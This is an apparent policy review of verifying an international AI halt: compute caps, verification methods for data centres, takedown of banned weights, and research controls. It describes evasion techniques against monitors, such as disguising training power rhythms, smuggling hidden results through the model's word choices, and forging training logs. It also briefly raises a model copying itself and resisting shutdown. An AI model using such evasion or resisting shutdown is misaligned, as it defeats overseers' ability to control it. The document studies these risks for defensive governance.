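Governments may lose the option of a halt without warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power over a network instead of owning chips. Barnett expects these steps to cost relatively little and argues that they would let a later government choose a halt.

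The ratings are informed judgements, and Barnett attaches no probabilities to them. The argument for acting before the evidence arrives could also support almost any extension of monitoring, because without knowing where the point of no return is, nobody can show that a particular control came too early. The argument is most persuasive for the cheap measures Barnett recommends, and much less so for anything that reaches into homes.

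### Restrict research, widen monitoring, or let the ban expire

Like the critics, Scher and colleagues expect that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithmic progress continued at its historical rate. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor these computers, and they say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they would do it instead because it could slow the algorithmic progress that makes wider monitoring necessary.

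Algorithmic progress would have to slow a great deal. To keep a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today out of reach of 16 H100s for ten years, the compute it needs could fall by a factor of no more than 1.7 a year. For thirty years, the limit would be 1.2, or about 1.4 for a capability that needs 10^28 FLOP today. Since Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, their restrictions would have to stop most progress everywhere. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary for any restraint that lasted more than a few months, and warns that rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research.

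A government unwilling to restrict research could widen monitoring in stages, starting with owners of eight AI chips, then adding owners of one, and only later people with powerful gaming computers. The early stages would affect few private individuals. But each time the government lowered the threshold, it would bring in more owners than the time before while gaining only the same amount of time, and it would have to keep lowering the threshold unless research progress slowed.

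Plan A, with its target of 2040, comes closest to accepting an expiry date. It would require companies to publish their training methods so that no single firm gets too far ahead, but publication would also help anyone with hidden chips. One participant in the LessWrong thread concluded from Anthropic's figures that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that the pause could not last as long.

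An expiring ban would avoid the need to monitor ordinary computers and could still give safety researchers more time. But negotiators would find it hard to choose the expiry date. For the same 10^26 capability and the same 16 chips, the date could be anywhere from 16 months to nearly five years away, depending on which published estimate of r they use.

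## Can compliance be checked without exposing private data?

Whatever size limit a treaty set, the owners of larger clusters would have to let inspectors monitor their hardware. The hospital with 24 H100s would be analysing its patients' scans in a data centre open to foreign officials, perhaps one that also held a company's unreleased model or an army's logistics software. The inspectors would need to find out whether anyone had trained a forbidden model there, without learning anything about the patients, the company's methods or the army's plans.

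Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the operator described it?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Are there any chips that nobody declared?

An operator who wanted to cheat would do so on whichever of these four questions the inspectors answered least well, so a system that handles three perfectly and ignores the fourth gives little protection.

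| Method | What goes in | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurement | Readings from a meter on a chip or a building | Whether the main job looks like training | Models, data and code, unless the readings are very detailed | Tests on real chips; only simulations for whole buildings |
| Network measurement | Samples or hashes of the traffic between machines | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The contents, if the inspector gets only hashes | Designs and early pilots |
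| Signed chip logs | The chip's own record of the code, model and data it used | What work the chip did | The contents, if software checks the log in a secure facility | Limited versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Hashes and re-runs | Hashes of every record, and full data for a random sample | Whether the sampled records are true | Everything except the verdict | Early pilots |
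| Secure enclaves | Encrypted models, data and tests | The result of an agreed test | The model and the data | On sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Private data that never leaves the operator | That a declared computation is correct | The weights, and if necessary the inputs | Working prototypes, still expensive |
| Approved-model checks | A model's answers and a trusted copy of the model | Whether the approved model wrote the answers | Weights and conversations, if the check runs in a secure facility | Working software |

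### Measuring from outside

In each step of training, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. A model that is answering customers doesn't produce such a regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that monitors a data centre's power supply for this rhythm. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways they tried to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs over a whole day. In small experiments, training this way took 93–267% more computation to reach the same quality.

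These results provide little evidence about small violations. The simulated training run used 90% of the workload's power, and the honest data centres it was compared with also ran several small training jobs in the background. The detector therefore shows whether training is a data centre's main job, but a forbidden run on a few chips could look like one of those background jobs.

A probe on each chip gives a much clearer signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They also tried to disguise training. The most effective method mixed a light form of fine-tuning with ordinary inference, and the software recognised 48–88% of that training, depending on the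 model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%. All the disguises slowed training, by 28–69%.

Chips also have built-in sensors that can be read with no overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these readings, including power, temperature and memory use, to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguised cases. About 3% of other work was mistaken for training, so a single round of checks in a data centre with 10,000 chips doing no training could flag about 300 of them. The operator could also forge the readings, because its own software reports them, so Gargiulo and Kulp prefer a probe that belongs to the inspector.

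Besides recognising training, inspectors want to know whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. An operator might run 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and declare work that efficient software could finish in 600,000. The other 120,000 chip-hours could be due to inefficient code, or they could hide a training run of about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Power readings can't easily show which. Baker and colleagues point out that the share of a chip's capacity in use can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, and that its relationship to power is complicated.

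For data centres that rent out their chips, IAPS suggests a simpler check that needs no new hardware. Auditors would use allocation logs and billing records to work out how much computation each customer had bought, without learning anything about the customer's data. A customer could still split a job among several cloud companies, and to detect this the companies would have to share customer information with one another.

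### Committing to a record

To find out what the chips were doing, inspectors need a record that the operator can't secretly change. The chips could write this record themselves. A chip that runs only approved system software could sign a statement for each job, naming the model, code and data it used. A counter that only goes up would reveal any deleted entries. Baker and colleagues say that a limited version of this already exists as open-source software, but the inspectors would have to trust the chip.

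Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording the traffic outside the chips instead. Their design uses hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different number. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. In the hospital's case, the procedure would go like this:

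1. A device on every cable into and out of the data centre computes hashes of the scans going in and the reports coming out.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator gets a copy of the same signal, to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
3. Some time later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching scans, reports and model to a secure facility, which checks that they produce the same hashes.
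5. The facility runs the model on the scans again and tells the inspectors whether the results match.

The inspectors and the operator both have to trust the facility. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the operator controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. This assures the inspectors that nobody has tampered with the test, and the operator that only the verdict gets out.

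Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. The largest gap they found is that an operator could smuggle out the results of hidden work in the model's answers, by choosing between words to which the model gives almost equal probability. They estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per word fragment. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 busy chips could, in the worst case, leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

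### How many samples are enough?

If a fraction p of the segments in a log are false and inspectors re-run n of them at random, the probability that they pick at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the segments are false and inspectors re-run 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For 95% confidence, inspectors need roughly 3/p samples, where p is the fraction of segments that are false. The length of the log makes almost no difference.

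Inspectors need many more samples when the forbidden run is small compared with the data centre's total work. A hundred thousand H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft superintelligence agreement, in under three hours, or about 0.03% of a year's work. If the operator disguised one such run as something else, 300 samples from the year's log would find it only about 9% of the time, and the inspectors would need about 9,500 samples to reach 95%. That would be manageable, because if each segment were an hour's work by one chip, 9,500 segments would be about 0.001% of the total.

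A false record that passes the test is a more serious problem. An operator could submit a "training program" that just copies finished weights out of a data file, which would give the same result every time it was run. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as making the operator train on the data in a random order and checking that the model remembers what it saw most recently. They say it is unclear which combination of defences would be enough.

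Sampling also cannot detect chips that are missing from the log. A country with 30,000 undeclared chips, the number that could escape Plan A in the earlier example, could pass all 9,500 re-runs because everything it had declared would be true. Inspectors would have to find those chips by tracking the supply chain or acting on a tip.

### When honest runs disagree

Checking work by re-running it is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips perform such additions in whatever order is fastest at the time, and a small difference in the result can change a word of the answer and everything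 after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different answers.

Baker and colleagues propose ways to remove the variation. Operators would record the random numbers used to choose each word, and inspectors would re-run whole batches of requests, since in some models one customer's request can affect how the model handles another's. Whole-number arithmetic would avoid most of the rounding problem. Baker and colleagues conclude that these steps should make inference exactly repeatable, although training is harder. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software in 2026 that makes a leading model's results repeatable with supposedly little loss of speed.

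Karvonen and colleagues accept some variation and measure it. The inspector runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random numbers and checks whether it would have chosen each fragment of the output. When the operator is honest, over 98% of the fragments match. If the operator secretly uses a cheaper version of the model with heavily rounded weights, the check almost always detects it within 300 fragments.

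This makes it practical to check that a data centre runs only approved models. The inspector needs a copy of the weights, but if the model is secret, the copy could stay in the secure facility. Customers could also use the check to make sure they are getting the model they paid for. Karvonen and colleagues have already applied it to companies that sell access to an open-weight model from Meta.

### Enclaves and proofs

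A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that even the chip's owner can't see inside. The operator supplies an encrypted model and the inspector an encrypted test, and only a program that both have approved can read them. The program runs the test and the chip signs the result. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests using enclaves to show that the model a country submits for evaluation is the one it trained or deployed. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined.

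The H100 has such an enclave, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the technology as needing more research before governments could rely on it. Its security record is poor. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features in 2024, and that individuals with small budgets have broken into leading companies' chips. Many such flaws cannot be fixed in existing chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

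Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than a secure chip. The operator publishes a commitment to the model, similar to a hash, and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can check that the committed model produced the answer, but the proof reveals nothing about the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by network layer so that many machines can work on it at once, and compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is a design for companies that sell access to their models and want to keep the weights secret.

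The main obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof, which is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by the time they need per weight and word fragment. At the rate of zkLLM, a system from 2024, a proof for the letter to the railway would take about 50 minutes if the model had 100 billion weights. FlashProve, which runs on a newer chip, would take about 56 seconds. An H100 at full speed writes the letter in 0.2 seconds, so even the faster proof would take nearly 300 times as long as writing the letter.

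Proofs of training are even less practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 130.6 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 512 tokens (word fragments). At that rate, the same machine would take about 100,000 years to prove an entire training run of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could only ask for proofs of random samples of the run.

Other methods need less computation but reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a model's calculations in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's work. The inspector then checks a few paths through the network, which reveals some of the weights. The method also depends on an assumption about how the internal values of different models differ.

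Like a re-run, even a perfect proof shows that the hospital's model read the scans correctly, but not that the chips did nothing else that night.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and looked for combinations of methods that could make up for one another's weaknesses. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four of the inspectors' questions:

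- **Security features in the chips** would give the most exact picture of the work, but the inspectors would have to trust complicated hardware from a possible rival.
- **Network taps** would record samples of the data passing between chips. Inspectors could add them to existing machines, although the best versions would require new hardware close to the chips. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.
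- **Physical sensors**, combined with re-runs, would show whether the declared work explained the chips' activity. They are simple devices, but their margins of error are wide.
- **Whistleblower programmes** would give employees a safe way to report violations.
- **Interviews** might expose lies or inconsistencies among staff.
- **National intelligence agencies** could look for violations without the other side's cooperation.

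Together, the layers raise the chance of detection, and they also make one another harder to evade. A government that wanted to fake its chips' logs would need hardware specialists, any of whom might reveal the scheme. If it built a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, it would have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one.

As a made-up example, suppose three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. But Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely independent", and some share equipment. Network taps and physical sensors would probably both rely on the secure facility for analysis, so a successful attack on that facility could defeat both.

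The layers that depend on people could start with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also concludes that most methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for them.

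Another difficulty is that Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while the draft agreement would also cover much smaller ones. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit for a training run. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters of 17 chips. A margin of error that is acceptable when inspectors are looking for the largest projects could be large enough to hide a run that the draft forbids.

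Engineers have begun building parts of the system. Besides its own pilot, Amodo describes a test site where the start-up Lucid Computing is trying out verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks the methods and publishes the results, including the failures. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools.

A government that needed to act quickly could do without most of this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside a company's staff, question them, and use AI agents to search its files for violations. This would probably be effective soon, but it gives up much of the privacy that the other methods are meant to protect. Plan A would reduce that loss by making companies publish their training methods anyway, though the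 hospital's patient records would still need protection.

### Would these methods work for a ban on autonomy?

Amodo argues that every verification scheme should use structured transparency, in which the parties agree on a narrow list of claims that outsiders can check and keep everything else private, including model weights and customers' data. Bostrom used the same term for his design in which surveillance officials see only the information they need.

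Compute caps suit this principle well because "these chips did not train a model" is a narrow claim. Inspectors can test it with a power meter, which does not record what anyone typed. Amodo's other examples are that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, and that a training run is using the agreed code and data. None of these claims covers what a model does for its users after it has passed the tests.

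To enforce a ban on autonomy, inspectors would have to check a different kind of claim, such as "no agent took more than ten actions in a row without a person's approval". Neither power readings nor proof that the approved model was running would show the difference between the letting agency's two days, so inspectors would need the agent's logs, which include the tenants' names and debts.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to check logs without showing them to an official. An AI auditor could read the logs inside the secure facility and report only whether they complied. The operator could then wipe the auditor's memory. The researchers consider this a future possibility, since today's agents may not be reliable enough.

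Even a low error rate could compromise many people's privacy. Suppose one session in 100,000 broke the rule. The auditor would have to read about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, and those sessions would contain three on average. If it also wrongly flagged one honest session in a thousand, someone would have to look into about 300 false alarms to find the three real violations. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear results with requests for clarification, then a focused investigation, and if necessary more intrusive access. People whose sessions were wrongly flagged could therefore lose the privacy they had been promised.

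Operators would also have to keep the logs, so a ban would have to restrict the option some AI companies give customers of storing nothing. Baker and colleagues propose keeping data for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or exempting customers who have little data. That exemption makes sense for a rule about large projects, but an autonomy ban is meant to cover users like the letting agency, which would be exempt.

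Some of the evidence might never reach the data centre. If the agency rented its model from a cloud provider, the provider's record would include the request to pay the plumber, but the clerk's click might be recorded only on the office computer. Inspectors would have to collect logs from the agency too, or accept its word.

According to the LessWrong post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a regulator without access to the details can enforce only coarse rules such as compute caps. Whether a system is autonomous is one of those details, so a ban on autonomous AI would need either much more access or a coarse substitute such as Aguirre's caps.

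### Chips, leaks and new rules

Each side would have to trust equipment that the other might have made. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review that concluded no single method of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own device avoids the problem by splitting the light in the optical cables, so each side can use its own processors to check the other's. The problem is harder to avoid in the secure facility, which needs chips that can repeat the operator's work. If these were American, Chinese inspectors might suspect a hidden defect. They could ask for a version of the program that runs on Chinese chips, or simulate the American ones in software. An expert told Baker and colleagues that simulation costs around 10,000 times as much, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

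Measurements can also reveal more than inspectors need. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and have reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model were active. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using cruder instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with readings taken 256 times less often.

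The result of a compliance check can itself reveal private information. A "yes" or "no" is far too short to contain a model's weights, but it can reveal a secret if the question is whether an air base is training models on radar data. Companies and armies would therefore want to approve every question in advance. Inspectors have a reason to keep some questions hidden, because an operator who knows the test can prepare for it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some tests and keeping others confidential, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice if the tests changed.

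Baker and colleagues note that the same equipment could test for many different rules, including limits on military models and a requirement that widely used models promote norms such as truthfulness. Replacing the test program would be easy, and it would let a facility that checks a random sample of conversations for signs of a forbidden agent search them for forbidden opinions instead.

The safeguards in these designs mostly protect the operator and the inspectors from each other. Both can examine the equipment and refuse to run a program they haven't approved. The hospital's patients and the agency's tenants have no such veto. If the company and the governments agreed to search the data for something new, the cryptography would work just as well for that search, and the patients and tenants might never find out.

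## Can banned model weights be found and taken down?

Inspectors can visit a data centre, but a model file can be on any storage device in the world. A top open-weight model is about one terabyte and takes a little over two hours to download over a gigabit connection. It could run on a 16-chip cluster, which is too small to be monitored under the draft superintelligence agreement. Unlike seizing a chip, which stops its owner from using it, deleting a model file leaves every other copy working.

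Suppose a government bans the open-weight model that the letting agency runs in its office, after thousands of people have downloaded it. Officials would have to recognise the copies, get them removed, and confirm that none were left.

### Recognising a copy

The simplest method is for officials to publish the banned model's hash and for hosting sites to check every upload against it. A site would hardly ever flag the wrong file, because two different files practically never have the same modern hash. But any change to a file changes its hash, so the check would miss every altered copy. Many copies are altered for innocent reasons, since developers routinely fine-tune models, compress them to fit smaller machines or merge several into one.

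Fingerprinting methods try to recognise altered copies of a model from features that survive the alterations. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads samples from fixed positions in a model's file and compares them with samples from 37 well-known models. For a typical small model, it reads only 100–300 megabytes of about 15 gigabytes and takes around two minutes on an ordinary laptop. In the paper's main test, the tool identified the correct parent of all 13 derived models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

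That is a good result, but the test was small. Even with no errors in 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million repositories, so a 2.8% rate would wrongly flag about 81,000 of them.

An examiner who can't get a model's weights has to work from its answers. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models' answers to the same questions change when small typing errors are introduced. It needs 200 responses from each model, which any ordinary customer could collect, but it finds far fewer copies than methods that require access to the model's internals. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) tested three such methods. The table shows how many derived models each method found when its threshold allowed 1% of unrelated models to match by mistake.

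| Method | What the examiner needs | Derived models found |
|---|---|---|
| SetPrint | The model's answers | 40% |
| REEF | Its internal activity on test questions | 63% |
| HuRef-ICS | Some of its weights, and test inputs | 89% |
| SELF | Some of its weights | 98% |

The two teams used different selections of models, though REEF scored 63% in both papers.

Even a 1% false-match rate can produce far more false matches than real ones, because most models on a hosting site would be unrelated to the banned one. If 1,000 of the 2.9 million repositories contained altered copies (an invented figure), SELF would flag about 980 of them along with 29,000 unrelated repositories, so only about one in 31 flagged repositories would contain a real copy.

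A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more copies. Bin Adil and Aamir chose a strict one because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, and in doubtful cases their tool gives no firm result. That makes sense for a dispute over who copied whose model, but an agency trying to contain a catastrophically dangerous model would probably choose a looser threshold, since one missed copy could do more harm than thousands of wrongly suspended uploads. A developer whose project was wrongly suspended from a public site could appeal and get it back within days, but a mistaken search of someone's home is harder to put right.

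Weight fingerprints also cannot link a banned model to a new model trained on its answers, because the two share no weights. Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that their tool would withstand a determined attempt to disguise a model.

### Three places to look

| Place | What officials would examine | Whose privacy is at stake | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hosting sites | Files that anyone can already download | Almost nobody's | Copies that people keep to themselves |
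| Cloud providers | Customers' stored files, or the models running on rented chips | Customers', most of whom have no banned model | Encrypted files, and all machines outside the cloud |
| Private devices | The contents of computers and drives | Everyone's | Drives that nobody has plugged in |

Cloud providers could limit the intrusion by checking only which model is running, as Karvonen and colleagues' method does. Searching customers' stored files is more invasive because the provider would also have to process their documents and photographs.

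The large size of model files would help a little in searching private devices. Scanning software could skip files smaller than a few gigabytes, and so ignore nearly all of a person's letters and pictures. But the software would still run on people's own devices and report to the authorities. A business such as a letting agency could also keep a spare copy of a model on an unplugged drive, where the software couldn't detect it.

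### What takedown has achieved so far

The best evidence comes from image generators that people have adapted to make pornography, often of real women without their consent. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 models on eight hosting sites whose makers advertised the models for purposes the main sites prohibit or restrict. About 41% were copies that one site had taken from another. CivArchive, an archive that publishes no content policy, listed 8,318 of the models. Of these, 997 were still available there after Civitai, the largest host in the study, had removed them.

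Civitai tightened its policy on 23 April 2025, and users moved models en masse to CivArchive the next day. In May, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) concludes that models released this way "cannot be fully recalled" even if the sites later change their rules.

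Hosting sites could do more to keep banned models off their platforms. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) notes that Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for child-abuse imagery, so a site can stop some material before it is posted. Just 424 accounts had uploaded the files that CivArchive linked to on Hugging Face, so the archive is also less scattered than it looks. Wang and colleagues want hosting sites to share the hashes of models they remove. That would probably catch many re-uploads, because people who archive a model usually want to keep it intact.

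Kamachee and colleagues argue that takedown is still useful once copies exist. They cite research on piracy that found removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated files. Many people who make abusive deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so even a modest obstacle prevents some abuse.

This argument works well when the harm depends on how many people use a model. If the worry is that thousands of careless offices will give the letting agency's model control of their bank accounts, removing it from the main sites would help a great deal. Removal would help much less with a model that one capable group could use to cause a catastrophe, because such a group is the least likely to give up when a download link stops working.

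### How far earlier searches went

Matching known images of child abuse is the most successful precedent. For years, large internet companies have compared uploads with lists of hashes that child-protection organisations maintain. Their tools, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, give similar pictures similar hashes, so resizing an image does not hide it. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, one of those organisations, calls the technology effective and privacy-preserving. The companies search their own servers for images that hardly anyone may lawfully possess. They can find only images that someone has already identified, and a list of banned models would have the same limitation.

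In August 2021 Apple tried to extend this method to people's phones. The phone would compare photographs with a list of known images before uploading them to Apple's online storage, and Apple's staff would review an account after about 30 matches. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers made pairs of different pictures that the system treated as the same. The most important objection was that a government could order Apple to add other material to the list. Apple postponed the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022.

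A list of banned models' hashes would be easier to audit than Apple's list of child-abuse image hashes. Only a few organisations are allowed to view those images, but anyone who had downloaded a model before the ban could check whether a published hash matched it. A later government could still replace the audited list with a secret one.

The European Union has argued about scanning private messages since 2022, when the European Commission proposed rules that would have covered encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its position in November 2025, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Interim rules that let companies scan voluntarily then expired, and the European Parliament fast-tracked their revival (Lekander, 2026, *EU now one step away from reviving private message scanning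 rules*).

The revived rules took effect in July 2026 and last until 3 April 2028. They exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Negotiators have provisionally left such messages out of the permanent law too. They still disagree about whether companies may look for new images and for adults grooming children, or only for known images. Parliament wants searches to target particular suspects and to be approved in advance. The negotiators are due to meet next on 8 December 2026.

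Apple and the EU both stopped short of searching everyone's devices for images of child abuse, even though that cause has very broad support. Governments might go further if they believed a model file could kill millions of people. They would first have to persuade the public of that, and the file would look like any other large file.

American controls on encryption are a close precedent for a ban on model weights, because the government was trying to stop software from spreading. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, released in 1991, reached other countries anyway. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back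 into working software. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

U.S. export controls on encryption affected what large companies sold, but they could not control what individuals copied. For years, American firms sold foreign customers browsers with deliberately weak encryption. In 1995, a French researcher broke the encryption on one message from such a browser in eight days.

A ban on weights would have some advantages over those controls. A top model of one terabyte would fill more than 300 million printed pages, so nobody could export it as a book. A worldwide ban would also apply in the countries where PGP remained available despite the controls. But copying a terabyte today is about as easy as copying PGP was then, and the ban would have to make people give up copies they already had, which the export rules never attempted.

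### Proving that a file is gone

If a developer agreed to delete a dangerous model it had trained, inspectors could watch the staff wipe every drive they handed over, but could not know whether there was another. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Training creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save its weights at regular intervals. Tamper-proof training logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights through physical signals from the chips, which would be easier for the developer than for any outsider.

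An honest developer could not prove its honesty, so Barnett thinks creating such a model should lead at least to monitoring of what the developer runs and continued surveillance for leaks. Even that might start after someone had already taken a copy. If only a small group had the weights, the authorities might stop them from spreading further but would struggle to confirm that they had. If the weights were public and could run on an unmonitored cluster, Barnett thinks preventing their use could become effectively impossible.

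A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even harder to remove. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might fail.

### Plan A's alternative

Under Plan A, from 2030 the US and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models, but nobody would search for the old ones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says this requires no surveillance of the public, because the rule applies to a few large companies, most of them Chinese. He still calls it "a genuine cost to freedom".

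Banning open weights may sacrifice little. Alexander points out that recent open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion. Plan A's rule that companies must publish their training methods would also let others with enough chips build comparable models. The plan forecasts about ten companies with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035, spread over three to six countries. Alexander is less confident, and fears that a government might adopt the ban on open weights but leave out the rules meant to spread power. His worry seems justified, since the ban would suit a government and its favoured companies, which would lose their lead if they had to publish their methods.

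Image generators offer some evidence that acting before release works better than takedown. Stability AI trained the first versions of its Stable Diffusion model on data that included pornography, then filtered the pornography out of the data for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexually explicit variants of the first versions on Civitai, but only 186 of version 2. They caution that other differences between the versions may have contributed to the gap. The first versions stayed in use because Stability AI could not take them back.

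Plan A would leave old models in circulation in the same way, and by 2030 they could be quite capable. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return only with extra safeguards. Alexander expected open-weight models to match it within six to twelve months, years before Plan A's cut-off. Anyone who had downloaded one could keep it and improve it with a better scaffold. The plan therefore works only if the last open models are not so dangerous that governments need to track them down. It also depends on security at the companies, because if a thief published a newer model, governments would face the search they had hoped to avoid.

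### Where private searches would begin

A government could do quite a lot before searching private machines. It could require hosting sites to share hashes and check public uploads for altered copies, with a right of appeal. It could also forbid cloud companies from running listed models, and test services that sell access to models by buying answers from them.

A government could also make possession illegal. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger tsvibt compares a ban on certain AI programs to the laws against hacking, which presumably deter many people even though software piracy is common. A letting agency with a banned model, for example, would probably delete it once a lawyer had explained the penalties. If an owner refused, police could apply for a warrant to search a particular office, as they do for other illegal goods.

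With these powers, the authorities would remove a banned model from most businesses and make it hard for newcomers to find. They would not find a copy whose owner used a machine too small for inspectors to monitor and gave nobody a reason to suspect anything. To find that copy, they would have to search the computers of people they had no reason to suspect, and even then they could not show that it was the last one.

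## Would AI researchers have to be licensed, watched or stopped from travelling?

A better way of training a top model may fit in a few pages of notes or in somebody's memory, while the model itself fills a terabyte. Limits on hardware become less effective as researchers keep finding such methods, because the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, according to published estimates. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research itself. They also worry that kinds of AI other than today's large neural networks might need so little computation that limits on chips wouldn't affect them.

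### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII of the draft superintelligence agreement restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that work across scattered or unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. They include chip efficiency partly because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide.

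An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort this work into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and open it to the division for review. Governments would have to stop prohibited research and prevent anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban would cover all these activities because otherwise a company in one country could hire someone in a second to run chips in a third, and each government could say that the research was happening somewhere else.

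Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities, but researchers may not always know whether it does. Suppose an engineer at the hospital with 24 chips is training a model to read scans, and finds a change to the code that halves the computation needed. She can publish the change if it works only on scans, but if it also works on language models, it is what the draft calls an inadvertent discovery, and she would have to report it through a secure channel and keep it from her colleagues. She may have to try it on a language model to find out, and that experiment could itself be prohibited.

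A law could judge researchers by their intent instead. tsvibt notes that courts already do this when they decide whether a killing was murder, and asks whether they could do the same for attempts to build AI more capable than people. That would protect the engineer, who only wanted to read scans faster. But her method would be just as useful to someone with other plans, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues judge research by what it does.

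### Interviews, auditors and monitored computers

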